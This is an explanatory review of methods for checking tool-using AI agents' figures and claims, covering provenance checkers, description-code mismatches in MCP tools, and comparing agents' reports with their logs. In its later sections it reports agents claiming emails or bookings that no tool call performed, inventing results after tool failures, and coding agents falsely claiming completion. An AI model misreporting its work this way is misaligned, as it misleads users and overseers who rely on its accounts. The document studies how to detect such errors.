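Value matching is right 76% of the time only because about 75% of the labeled figures were traceable to begin with. Most rejections of misplaced numbers come from the context score. Adding the decoy test doesn't make the certifications more reliable on these figures, and it causes the checker to miss 17 traceable ones. But it reduces the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certifies from 19% to 1%, which would matter for an agent that makes numbers up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use both tests by default, and suggest the context score alone for people who only worry about misplaced numbers.

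With both tests, the PPV is 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On the held-out sample, 27 of 29 were right. The researchers fixed these strict settings before labeling any figures, so they could not have tuned them to the labels.

The checker certifies only 23% of claims, however. To see why, the researchers examined 37 traceable figures from the development sample that it had failed to certify:

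- In 13 cases it had found the right record, but the score was just below the threshold. Typically the sentence gave several numbers, so many of the surrounding words belonged to the other ones.
- In six cases the decoys matched equally well, because the agent had saved a dense grid of similar results.
- In 18 cases a different record scored best, often a log line or a record with a vague label.

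The researchers also tried replacing the word count with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. With the threshold set for the same reliability, this version certified 21 figures instead of 57. Embeddings recognize paraphrases well, but the difference between a mean and a standard deviation may depend on three letters in a label such as `rel_l2_std`.

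### Why an uncertified figure is a poor flag

A developer could flag every figure that the checker doesn't certify. The 60 real claims in the held-out sample show what effect this would have.

| | Unsupported | Traceable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not certified | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| Certified | 2 | 27 | 29 |
| All | 14 | 46 | 60 |

The alarm would catch 12 of the 14 unsupported figures, a recall of 86%. But 19 of its 31 flags would be on traceable figures, which gives a PPV of 39% and a false-positive rate of 41%. The sample understates the false-positive rate because it contains extra certified figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate from the held-out sample that the checker certifies only 34% of traceable figures in the submissions the sample came from, so the alarm would flag the other 66%.

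Flagging only the untraced figures, by contrast, would miss most of the unsupported claims. Judging from the study's counts, only five of the 211 labeled claims were untraced. All five were unsupported, but the other 48 unsupported claims would not have been flagged.

A better design treats "not certified" and "wrong" as separate results. *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking financial agents, accepts a claim only if every required check passes, and rejects it only if a deterministic check proves a violation. If a required check can't finish, or if the only evidence against the claim is a language model's opinion, the system abstains. The tracing checker should likewise abstain on unattributed and untraced figures, and a person should review them before anyone blames the agent.

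### A language model as the verifier

A language model can also judge whether a record supports a figure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' guide, the context of each figure and the three best-matching records, and asked it for one of the four labels. They compared its answers with the checker's on 129 claims not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable.

| Method | Figures accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of all traceable figures accepted |
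|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

When the language model accepted a figure, it was right as often as the checker, and it accepted almost all of the traceable figures. But it also accepted more of the unsupported ones. Of the 211 labeled claims, 53 were unsupported, and the language model accepted 19 of these (36%) while the checker accepted seven (13%). All 19 were real numbers from the wrong source, which was the most common fault in the sample.

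The language model's mistakes rarely coincided with the checker's. When both accepted a figure, they were wrong once in 52 cases. When only the language model accepted it, the figure was traceable in 40 of 50 cases. The researchers therefore suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the language model to sort the rest for human review. The language model is not an independent second opinion, though, because it receives only the records that the checker's search selected and has little evidence to use if the right one is missing.

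### Whole papers and a second judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on all 135 submissions. It produced results for 99, which contained 14,577 figures in total. Most of the others took too long to process or had too much data to store. On average, the checker certified 76% of the figures in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% in those by the other seven agents.

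The researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are rather than how readable their files are. As evidence, they report that the checker recognized 50% of Sol's traceable figures and 49% of everyone else's. But if 92% of Astra's certifications are right, about 70% of all its figures were both traceable and certified, so the checker must have recognized at least that share of its traceable figures. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from clearer labels or less crowded sentences. The checked sample for Astra included only four papers and 113 figures.

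The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated the integrity of Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as that of Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's figures. The judge applied only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each paper, so it may have looked mainly at headline results, which can be right even when a paper's other numbers are hard to trace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they have not labeled enough of this agent's figures to test it.

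The choice of judge affects the results too. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions again with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed six. The two agreed on 22 of the 30, and almost all the disagreements were over papers that only Claude passed. Each judge was consistent when it graded the same paper again, so random variation doesn't explain the difference. Both found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in those by open-weight models, which anyone can download.

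The second judge was most lenient toward agents from Anthropic, which also makes Claude, but the sample was too small to tell whether this was favoritism or chance. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files. Nobody has checked which judge was right when they disagreed, so a pass rate from such a benchmark means little without the judge's name.

### What a certification leaves open

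A certified figure matches a record, but the record may be wrong. Suppose the shop's agent had saved its average to a results file as `march_average_order_value: 84.37`. The checker would find the value, match its label to the sentence and certify the figure, although the average covers only 100 of the 1,240 orders. The program that calculated the average also wrote the label, and the label repeats the agent's mistake.

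The results also come from a narrow set of 18 labeled submissions, all papers in the computational and physical sciences from a single benchmark. The checker needs LaTeX sources and machine-readable result files. A customer service agent may have only a few tool results with field names like `value` and `total`, which provide little information for the context score. But a short log contains far fewer numbers than a research agent's files, so value matching might accept fewer wrong figures. The share of misplaced numbers could also differ, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues make no claim about agents in general.

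### Asking the agent to name its source

A checker that traces a figure afterward has to guess which record the agent used, unless the agent named the record when it wrote the figure. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for naming these records. Each claim gets an identifier and a link to its evidence, with details such as the field the agent read and the value it found there. A verifier then records whether the evidence supports the claim. The paper does not test a checker that uses this format.

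Without such links, errors can persist for a long time, whether people or agents keep the records. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook used by humans* (2026) examined a laboratory notebook that had no field connecting a stored number to its source file. People had typed in 26 values. In one group of studies, 11 of 14 values matched the data files, but in another only 2 of 12 did. Agents had recorded two further studies without storing any results as values. In one of these, an agent attached 397 files, which preserved the data but didn't show where each number came from.

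*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a method that checks figures just before the user sees them. A data server sends the model a set of reference values, each with an identifier, an entity, a period and a unit. The model writes each number together with the identifier of the value it is using. The software that displays the answer then compares the number with that value under a stated rule, which may require an exact match or allow rounding. It puts a badge on numbers that pass and a warning on those that fail. Only this software can add a badge, so the model can't produce one by writing "verified" in its answer.

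Numbers without an identifier appear without a badge, so coverage depends on how reliably the model adds identifiers. The comparison is also limited to the number and its unit, so if the model took the Philippines' growth rate of 5.7%, kept its identifier and placed it in a sentence about Vietnam, the number would still get a badge.

### Vibe-Trading

*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) applies the idea to a financial research agent that analyzes market data and tests trading strategies on past prices. The agent submits each draft answer with a list declaring where the numbers come from. The software around the model runs a three-part check on these declarations and removes them before the user sees the answer.

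Vibe-Trading keeps a set of admitted evidence, which can include eligible tool results and files written by its own calculation engine. It never treats a file that the model wrote or edited as engine output, even if the contents are identical to an engine file. Otherwise the model could write a number to a file and then cite the file as proof. The tracing checker described above is more vulnerable to this because it selects evidence mainly by file type, and an agent can write a made-up result into a JSON file. Vibe-Trading can apply the stricter rule more easily because it supplies the engine that runs the tests, whereas an agent that writes its own experiment code has no independent source of results.

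In scoped validation, the software compares each number only with the tool call, field or run that the agent named. If the agent attributes a return to one strategy test but the value comes from another, the figure fails. For a number that the agent calculated, the software checks that the formula gives the reported result and that every data value in it comes from admitted evidence.

If a figure fails the check, the software may repair the reference, fetch more evidence through read-only tools, or send the draft back to the model for revision. After a limited number of attempts, it removes the unsupported figures where it can and checks the rest of the answer again. If the answer still fails, the user gets a fallback message.

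Wu and colleagues tested the scoped check on 24 prepared claims about two strategy tests, each with four performance measures. Eight claims were valid, eight borrowed a value from the other test, and eight used a value from neither. The full check accepted all eight valid claims and rejected the other 16. A version that pooled the values from both tests accepted all eight borrowed ones, the same weakness value matching had on the research papers. These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would be right on an agent's own answers, where the declarations may be missing or wrong.

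In a small trial, a real model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed two tasks twice each, and all four runs calculated and saved the correct numbers. But the software released only one answer in full. It removed figures it classified as unsupported from two answers, and in the remaining run the user got a reply that declined to confirm results the agent had correctly saved. Four runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a check before release can withhold correct figures as well as wrong ones. The user then never receives the number, whereas a false flag from a check after release takes some of a reviewer's time.

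Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the check covers only certain forms of numbers and references, doesn't guarantee that units and financial interpretations are right, and doesn't automatically cover report files that tools generate. In the trial, both runs of one task reported a wrong unit. They priced a stock option and reported its theta, which measures how fast the option loses value over time. The reports gave the correct number from the right calculation, but described it as an annual figure when the tool had returned theta per day. For the call option in this task, the standard pricing formula gives a loss of about $6.41 a year, or less than two cents a day, so a reader would underestimate the loss several hundredfold.

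## Comparing a tool's description with what the tool does

A figure can come from the right tool result and still be wrong, because the agent interprets the result using the tool's description. In the order report, the agent treated 100 rows as all of March's orders because the description of `list_orders` was "all orders in a date range".

The model never sees a tool's code, so it can't check the description against it. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model picks the tool whose description best fits the request, so a poor description may lead it to call the wrong tool, or to call none when a suitable one exists. Even when the model picks the right tool, a bad description can lead it to misinterpret the result.

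In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a tool described as "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (OCR is software that reads text from images). The tool's code uploads the file to an external service. If an agent tells the user that the document never left the computer, its reasoning is sound but the description it relied on is misleading, and a more capable model would have no better evidence.

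### Seven kinds of mismatch

Shi and colleagues define description-code inconsistency (DCI) for a tool *T* = (*D*, *C*). *D* is everything the model sees, meaning the name, input schema and description, and *C* is the code. Φ stands for the functions a tool performs, and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or transmitted data. The subscript "claim" marks what the description conveys, and "act" marks what the code does:

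DCI(*T*) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

A tool is inconsistent if it lacks a function that its description lists, or if it has a function or effect that the description leaves out. The description may mention effects that never occur. For example, a tool can be consistent even if its description warns that it "may write temporary files" and it never does.

The definition covers seven subtypes, which the paper illustrates with variations on a file search.

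| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
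| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Also opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the search term |

The order tool is a case of overclaimed functionality because its code can't return all orders. The side effects in the last three rows usually leave the answer correct, but they can cause the agent to misreport what it did to the user's files or data.

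Some of the boundaries need judgment. For example, the formal definition of resource overconsumption includes a cost threshold, but the automated checker's instructions mention only "excessive resource consumption", so a language model has to decide where the threshold lies.

### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find such tools in servers written in Python. It reads the code without running it.

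1. **Find the tools.** The program searches for four common ways of registering a tool, such as the marker `@mcp.tool()` above a function. The description may be part of the marker. If not, MCP's software kit uses the function's docstring, a note that programmers write inside a function to explain it.
2. **Collect the code.** Starting from the tool's main function, the program follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It skips standard libraries for jobs such as arithmetic.
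3. **List sensitive operations.** Web requests, file deletions and reads of secret keys go into a separate list, with details such as web addresses where the code fixes them in advance.
4. **Ask about consistency.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the description and the code with a prompt to determine whether they agree. It returns a score from 0 to 100, an explanation and, if it finds a mismatch, the subtype.
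5. **Ask about inconsistency.** In a separate request, the same model receives the same material with a prompt to look for deviations.
6. **Arbitrate.** If the two labels are the same, that label is the verdict. If they differ, even if only in the subtype, a third prompt supplies both explanations. It instructs the model to examine the code and description before considering either explanation, and to dismiss trivial objections.

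The opposite prompts are there because language models tend to lean toward whatever answer a question suggests.

Following function calls three levels deep is enough for most projects' own code. In an analysis of 9,975 tools, 84.5% of the call chains ended within two levels, and at the third level only 4.7% of further calls led to more of the project's own functions. But 43% led to external libraries, whose code the program doesn't read. For example, if a line in the code of `list_orders` stops after 100 rows, the model's input will include that line. But the limit may instead come from the shop's web service, which sends 100 orders per page by default. The input then shows only a web request, and the model can't detect the problem without other information about the service.

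### How often DCIChecker is right

To test the checker, Shi and colleagues sampled 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two of the researchers independently labeled every tool, and a third settled disagreements. They also tested each prompt separately. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Method | Flags | Correct flags | PPV | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
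| Consistency prompt only | 97 | 93 | 96% | 47% |
| Inconsistency prompt only | 250 | 197 | 79% | 100% |
| Both prompts with arbitration | 200 | 192 | 96% | 97% |

The consistency prompt missed more than half of the inconsistent tools, while the inconsistency prompt raised 53 false flags. Of the 400 tools, 153 needed arbitration.

The recall of 97% overstates what a user should expect. Half of the sample consisted of flagged tools, but the checker flagged only 11% of the tools it judged in the full collection. Weighting the sample to match that collection gives a lower figure:

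- The checker flagged 1,907 tools. If 96% of the flags are right, about 1,831 of these tools are inconsistent.
- It passed 15,123 tools. It missed five of the 200 in the sample, or 2.5%, which suggests about 378 missed tools in total.
- Recall is therefore about 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378), or 83%.

Since the estimate of missed tools is based on only five cases, the true recall could plausibly be from 68% to 94%. Correction lowers the false-positive rate from 4% in the sample to about 0.5%, but the PPV doesn't need correcting. Shi and colleagues don't report whether the annotators could see the checker's verdicts, which might have influenced them.

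The same weighting shows how much the arbitration contributes. The inconsistency prompt flagged at least 50 of the 200 tools that the full checker had passed, but only five of those tools were inconsistent. In the full collection, at most about 39% of this prompt's flags would be correct, compared with 79% in the sample.

In a further test, the researchers selected 280 tools with accurate descriptions and used a language model to create inconsistent versions, 40 for each subtype of mismatch. DCIChecker caught 263 of the 280 mismatches and flagged only four of the accurate originals. It found all 40 overclaims but only 26 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions. The two prompts, used alone, flagged 259 and 355 tools, so they must have disagreed on at least 96, but the paper reports only 75 arbitrations. The single-prompt results may come from separate runs, which could explain the discrepancy.

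Ordinary security scanners miss most tools whose descriptions don't match their behavior, because they look for other problems. Of the 197 inconsistent tools in the real sample, Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 and the code scanner Semgrep flagged five.

### How common inconsistent descriptions are

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. DCIChecker could judge 89% of them, and the other 2,170 had no description. Some developers may leave out the docstring because they don't realize that the software kit uses it as the description. The checker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of those it could judge.

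Overclaiming was the most common subtype, accounting for 35% of cases. The four functional subtypes together made up 75%, and undeclared side effects made up the remaining 25%. Shi and colleagues suggest that many descriptions list features that developers intended to add but never did. For example, the description of a cryptocurrency exchange tool included "explicit user approval before execution", but its code submitted the order immediately. An agent using this tool could tell a user that no order would be submitted without their approval.

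About 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool, but the 183 servers with three or more flagged tools accounted for 60% of all cases. On servers with several flagged tools, two-thirds of those tools shared the server's most common subtype, perhaps because the developers reused a template. It therefore makes sense to check a server's other tools for the same fault after finding one bad description.

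These are percentages of published tools, not of tool calls. An unused tool counts as much as one that thousands of agents rely on, so the study doesn't measure how often agents act on a wrong description.

### MCPDiFF

The earlier figure of about 13% comes from MCPDiFF, the program Li and colleagues used to compare 10,240 servers with their documentation. MCPDiFF measures how much of a server's code the documentation covers.

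1. MCPDiFF parses the source code, which may be in any of several programming languages, and records which functions call which others.
2. It treats every function that no other function calls as a starting point, and follows the calls from there to build a call chain.
3. A language model reads each call chain and lists its features, meaning the things the code does. A language model also lists the features in the server's README and manifest, the files that introduce a software project and its contents.
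4. The program converts each feature into an embedding and measures how similar the two sets are.
5. The server's score is the share of the code's features that have a match in the documentation.

In the paper's example, a tool meant to look up a user's profile also updates the time of the user's last visit. If this were the server's only tool and its documentation mentioned only the lookup, one of two features would match, for a score of 50%.

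| Match level | Share of code features in the documentation | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 5,303 (52%) |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 (35%) |
| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 (11%) |
| Rare | Under 40% | 314 (3%) |

The bottom two levels contain 1,393 servers, or 13.6%, and these are the ones that Li and colleagues count as substantial mismatches.

The paper reports no test of the program's accuracy and no human check of its match levels, but it describes three servers as cases. One is longport-mcp, which connects agents to a brokerage service. Its README omits the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`, which place and cancel real trades. If the server offers these functions as tools, however, their names still appear in the tool list given to the model. The omission would then mislead the person who installs the server more than it would mislead the agent.

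The method can also count code that no agent can use. It treats a leftover function that nothing else calls as a starting point, and lowers the server's score if the documentation doesn't mention that function.

Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiFF from its published description because they found no runnable version that suited their test. Their version found 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools (46%) in their real sample. Among the artificial mismatches, it found 38 of 40 data leaks but only 11 of 40 overclaims. They don't report how many consistent tools it flagged. The test is somewhat unfair to the original program, which Li and colleagues designed to score whole servers.

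### Why the two rates can't be compared

It would be a mistake to conclude from 9.93% and 13.6% that the two studies roughly agree.

| | DCIChecker | MCPDiFF |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Tools | Servers |
| Description it reads | The text the model receives | README and manifest files |
| Overclaimed functions | Counts them | Ignores them |
| Threshold | Any meaningful mismatch | Under 80% of code features documented |
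| Servers | 2,214, all in Python | 10,240, in several languages |
| Result | 9.93% of tools | 13.6% of servers |

Counting servers doesn't make the two studies' results comparable. DCIChecker flagged at least one tool on 35% of its servers. A server with 20 accurate descriptions and one inaccurate one would count toward that 35% but might well get a high score from MCPDiFF.

How a method treats overclaims matters most for detecting wrong answers. Li and colleagues ignored them because they were looking for hidden functions that could be dangerous. The order tool has no hidden functions, but its code does less than its description promises. There would be no reason for MCPDiFF to mark it down, although the tool produced a wrong average.

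### Checking a tool from the outside

Many servers run on other companies' computers, where users can't read the code. Users can still compare a tool's description with other documents or with the tool's behavior.

**Comparing schemas.** Many tools pass requests on to an existing web service. The service's owner may publish a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists each operation with its parameters, types and limits. A checker can find the operation the tool uses and compare the two parameter by parameter. If the shop's specification listed a maximum of 100 orders per request, that limit would cast doubt on "all orders", and the checker would only have to find out whether the tool fetches further pages.

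The specification can be wrong too. *From REST to MCP* (2025), a study of generating MCP servers automatically from OpenAPI specifications, traced failures to differences between the specifications and the live services. For eight services, the login requirements were missing or wrong. Other specifications omitted required information, such as the version header that the note-taking service Notion requires, or gave a parameter a type that the service would not accept. If a tool's schema and the specification disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a test call may be needed to find out which.

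Software can easily verify that a tool's schema is well formed, but this reveals little about whether the tool's description is true. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports a test of 400 servers drawn at random from a registry of 24,135. Only 195 ran. They offered 2,766 tools, none with a fatal schema error. About 59% of the tools lacked MCP's optional safety annotations, which can state, for example, that a tool only reads data. Without these annotations, a checker has fewer statements to test. Methods that depend on running a tool can't assess the other 205 servers at all, because those servers did not run.

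In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for a related problem in MCP's official software kits, which sometimes fail to enforce the protocol's own rules. Servers built with these kits can inherit the gaps. Even a kit that enforced every rule would accept a false description, because the protocol has no rule requiring descriptions to be true.

**Running test calls.** Someone has to call a tool to learn what it really returns. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, made such calls to write better descriptions. For each tool, they prepared at least one task that should succeed and one that should return an error or nothing, plus others for unusual cases. When they asked a Yahoo Finance tool for Salesforce's share price on a single day, it returned nothing because its start and end dates must differ. An agent without this information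 might tell a user that no price exists for that day.

A tester can sometimes find an inaccurate description without knowing the right answer. For the order tool, the tester could request March as a whole and then each day separately. The request for the month would return 100 orders, while the daily requests would return 1,240 in total, as long as no day had more than 100. The two results can't both fit the description "all orders in a date range".

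Test calls can also reveal parameters that have no effect. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of configuration settings that a server accepts but doesn't enforce. If `list_orders` accepted a "refunded orders only" option and ignored it, an agent would present ordinary orders as refunded ones. A tester can change one parameter at a time and see whether the results change as they should. In such a case the description states what the developer intended, so the code should be corrected.

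Owotogbe and colleagues sorted 833 confirmed faults from 473 software projects into 11 categories and 27 subcategories. They then surveyed 55 developers of MCP servers, who had encountered an average of 20 of the 27 subcategories. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) started from 3,282 bug reports, of which 407 concerned MCP itself. They recommend that developers test whether responses have the correct form and content. Both studies provide useful lists of things to test, but they can't show how common each fault is because they draw on problems that people noticed and reported. A tool that returns too few rows without an error may never lead to a bug report.

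**Watching for side effects.** A tester can run the tool in an isolated copy of the system and record files, permissions, database contents and network traffic before and after the call. This would expose the PDF converter's upload, but it would miss an effect that occurs only with certain inputs. Some tools are also hard to test safely because a realistic call sends an email or moves money. The studies by Shi et al. and Li et al. analyzed code without running it, so neither shows how many of the mismatches a test call would have found.

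An accurate description can become wrong when the tool changes. The simplest precaution is to store a digital fingerprint of the tool list and repeat the tests whenever it changes. The tests also need to run on a schedule, with earlier results kept for comparison, because the operator of a remote server can change the code without changing the description, which leaves the fingerprint the same. Shi and colleagues name outdated documentation as one cause of inconsistency, but they examined each server only once, so their data don't measure how quickly accurate descriptions go out of date.

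### Vague descriptions and false ones

A tool's description can be vague, such as "Process local files", or false, such as "Returns all orders" for a tool that stops at 100. Vagueness is far more common. Hasan and colleagues scored the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers for "smells", signs of poor quality that are not necessarily errors. Three small language models rated six aspects of each description from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a smell.

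| Smell | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Doesn't state the tool's limitations | 89.8% |
| Doesn't explain when or how to use it | 89.3% |
| Doesn't explain the parameters | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Missing or unhelpful examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | 56% |

Altogether, 97.1% of the tools had at least one smell. The standard is demanding, since even a simple tool should have a description of at least three or four sentences. A single point in one rating can also decide the result. The Airbnb search tool received a 3, a 2 and a 3 for its purpose, and the average of 2.7 counted as a smell.

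The models rated the descriptions without seeing the code, so their scores don't measure whether a description is true. If someone rewrote the order tool's description as a clear paragraph with examples and added the sentence "There is no limit on the number of rows", its score would go up even if that sentence were false.

Wang and colleagues treat accuracy, which means agreement with the code, as a separate quality from completeness. Among 10,831 servers, they found 3,449 with wrong explanations of parameters, an accuracy problem, and 3,093 with no description of what a tool returns, a completeness problem. DCIChecker mixes the two, because one of its seven subtypes is ambiguous descriptions. The 9.93% of tools it flagged therefore include some whose descriptions are vague but not false.

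A false description casts doubt on every past answer that relied on the tool, so a reviewer should look those answers up in the run logs. A vague description more often wastes time and money. Hasan and colleagues describe a finance agent whose price tool description included "start and end" but not the date format. The agent downloaded several years of prices to answer questions about a single month.

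Fuller tool descriptions help, though not always. Hasan and colleagues added the missing parts of the descriptions and ran agents on 231 tasks. The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the agents needed 67% more steps and did worse in a sixth of the comparisons. The baseline results for three of the four models came from an earlier study, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to the changes.

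Models also use tools with better-written descriptions more often. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, several servers offered the same function, and a model picked the one whose description met the researchers' standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. A developer who asks a language model to improve a description without checking the code could therefore make matters worse. Models would call the order tool more often because its description was more persuasive, but it would still return 100 rows.

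## Comparing the agent's account of its tool use with the log

An agent can misreport its tool use even when the tools return complete and correct results. It may claim an action that no tool call performed, change a returned value, add content that no result supports, or leave out something the user needed. Each error requires a different check.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent when order 5512 will arrive and requests a receipt by email. The agent calls `get_order`, which returns a status of "shipped", a delivery date of March 14, and three items, one of them back-ordered until March 28. The agent replies: "Your order has shipped and will arrive on March 16. Our courier delivers before noon. I've emailed you the receipt."

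| Error | Answer | Log | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed action | "I've emailed you the receipt" | No call to `send_email` | Look for a successful call to a tool that sends email |
| Changed value | "March 16" | Delivery date: March 14 | Compare the date with the returned field |
| Unsupported addition | "delivers before noon" | Nothing about delivery times | Look for any result that supports the statement |
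| Omission | Nothing about the back-order | One item back-ordered until March 28 | Decide which fields the customer needed, then look for each in the answer |

Fixed rules can check the claims about the email and the date once a program has found them. The courier's hours and the missing item are harder, because checking them depends on what a sentence means or what the customer wanted to know. Even a simple flag for an unsent email needs care, because the shop's software may have emailed the customer a receipt automatically, even though the agent didn't send one.

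### Matching claimed actions to calls

An exact check of a claimed action has five steps.

1. **Find the claim.** The checker searches for statements of completed actions, such as "I've emailed" or "your booking is confirmed". A table links each verb to the tools that can perform the action.
2. **Find the call.** The log must contain a call to one of those tools that the software actually ran. A call that the model wrote but the software never executed doesn't count.
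3. **Check the status.** A call that failed or returned no result can't support a claim of success.
4. **Compare the arguments.** The recipient, order number and attachments in the call must match the claim.
5. **Check the effect.** If another tool can read the new state, the checker uses it to confirm the change.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows why a checker should examine the arguments of a tool call. An agent was told to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. It wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but its tool call included no attachment. A checker that only looked for a call to the email tool would have passed the claim. The false claim was in the email rather than in the agent's answer, so a checker also needs to read the text that agents put into tool arguments.

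In another run from the same evaluation, an agent clicked through a flight booking without taking the page snapshots that would have shown what happened. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed". It told the user that the booking was complete and both flights were in the calendar. The log supports the claim about the calendar but not the one about the booking, so the checker has to split such sentences into separate claims before comparing them with the log.

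Some agents report results without calling any tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A simple rule flagged a run if no tool had returned anything but the answer still asserted a result or a completed action. It flagged none of GPT-4o's 50 runs, 38.5% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's runs, and 42.5% of the runs by Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

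The main cause was the software around the models. In 469 runs with the proprietary models, no tool call was run. In 462 of these, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface. A developer who sees many such flags should check the software before attributing them to the model.

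On 734 runs without a tool call, 96.4% of the rule's flags were correct (its PPV), and it caught 66.3% of the cases it should have flagged (its recall). Gurram measured both figures against another language model's verdicts and calls them provisional until people have labeled the runs.

People can miss this error too. Gurram compared human labels for 85 runs from the same experiment with an exact check of the calls, their arguments, the resulting state and the values in the answer. The labels and the check disagreed on 18 runs. In eight of these, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result, and the annotators had accepted it. Their reference texts described the task but didn't contain the correct answer, so the annotators couldn't tell that the result was made up.

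Claims such as "I've double-checked the total" don't correspond to a specific tool. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a language-model judge a checklist for them. The judge lists the steps in the agent's plan, notes which ones the agent skipped without saying so, and names the call each skipped step would have needed. It also looks for phrases such as "Let's simulate", which can introduce data the agent invented after a tool failed.

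A successful call doesn't prove that the task succeeded. *RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on controlling robots. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and Codex 70.9%. In one comparison, telling the agent which of its actions had failed only reduced this share from 87.5% to 81.2%, because every action can work while the task fails. The images the agents had received often showed the failure. A fresh judge that saw only the final images recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

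### Comparing returned values with the answer

A crude check for changed values flags any answer containing a number that appears in no tool result. Gurram included this rule in a monitor for GPT-4o-mini, and it stopped 62 answers. Only 24% of these were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, so the rule did worse than picking answers at random. It had treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. (A crude text match decided which answers were wrong, so both percentages are rough.)

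Comparing fields works better. The program matches each row in the answer with a row in the tool result by identifying fields, such as the flight number and date. It converts both versions to the same format, so that "2:05 pm" equals "14:05", and then compares the remaining fields. It must also count the rows, because comparing fields won't detect a row missing from the answer.

*Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang's workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measures how often a deployed travel agent corrupts flight data. Hoang gave the agent saved lists of real flights and a fixed instruction to present them. This isolates the rewriting step, so the study doesn't test whether the agent would have searched for the right flights. Hoang ran each of 50 queries under four conditions, for 200 trials.

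In three conditions the model rewrote the list as a Markdown table, as JSON, or in a format that the model's interface enforces. All three averaged 87% to 89% on the study's accuracy score for fields, so 11% to 13% of the cells were corrupted. Typical errors were wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. Enforcing a format didn't help on average, because it can guarantee that an answer includes a departure time but not that the time is right.

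The scoring probably makes the share of altered values look higher than it was. According to Hoang's follow-up study, the score comes from the ICML paper and works like this:

- If the answer has as many rows as the tool result, its score is the share of compared fields that match.
- If the number of rows differs, its score is zero.

An answer that copied 55 of 74 flights perfectly would score zero, so the 11% to 13% can include correctly copied cells in incomplete tables. The strict rule makes sense for travelers, who could miss the best flight without knowing it existed.

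The three formats differed mainly on the largest results. Some answers silently dropped rows, and others broke off when they reached a streaming limit. Only the enforced format avoided both problems, and it took 1.5 times as long.

In the fourth condition, the server sent the flights to the user's screen as structured messages, separate from the model's text, so the model didn't rewrite the data. Every field was correct by construction, and the answers arrived 3.8 times faster than with Markdown. This removes the need to check the table against the tool result, but the model still writes the text around it, so a sentence such as "the cheapest flight leaves at 9:40" still needs that check.

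*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) extended the comparison to conversations. In one version of the agent, the model rewrote the flight table at every turn. The deployed version stored the flights outside the model. When a user asked for afternoon flights, for example, the model wrote only the filter settings, and ordinary code applied them. Over 24 scripted conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the deployed version got 92.3% of 339 turns fully right, compared with 45.7% for the version that rewrote the table.

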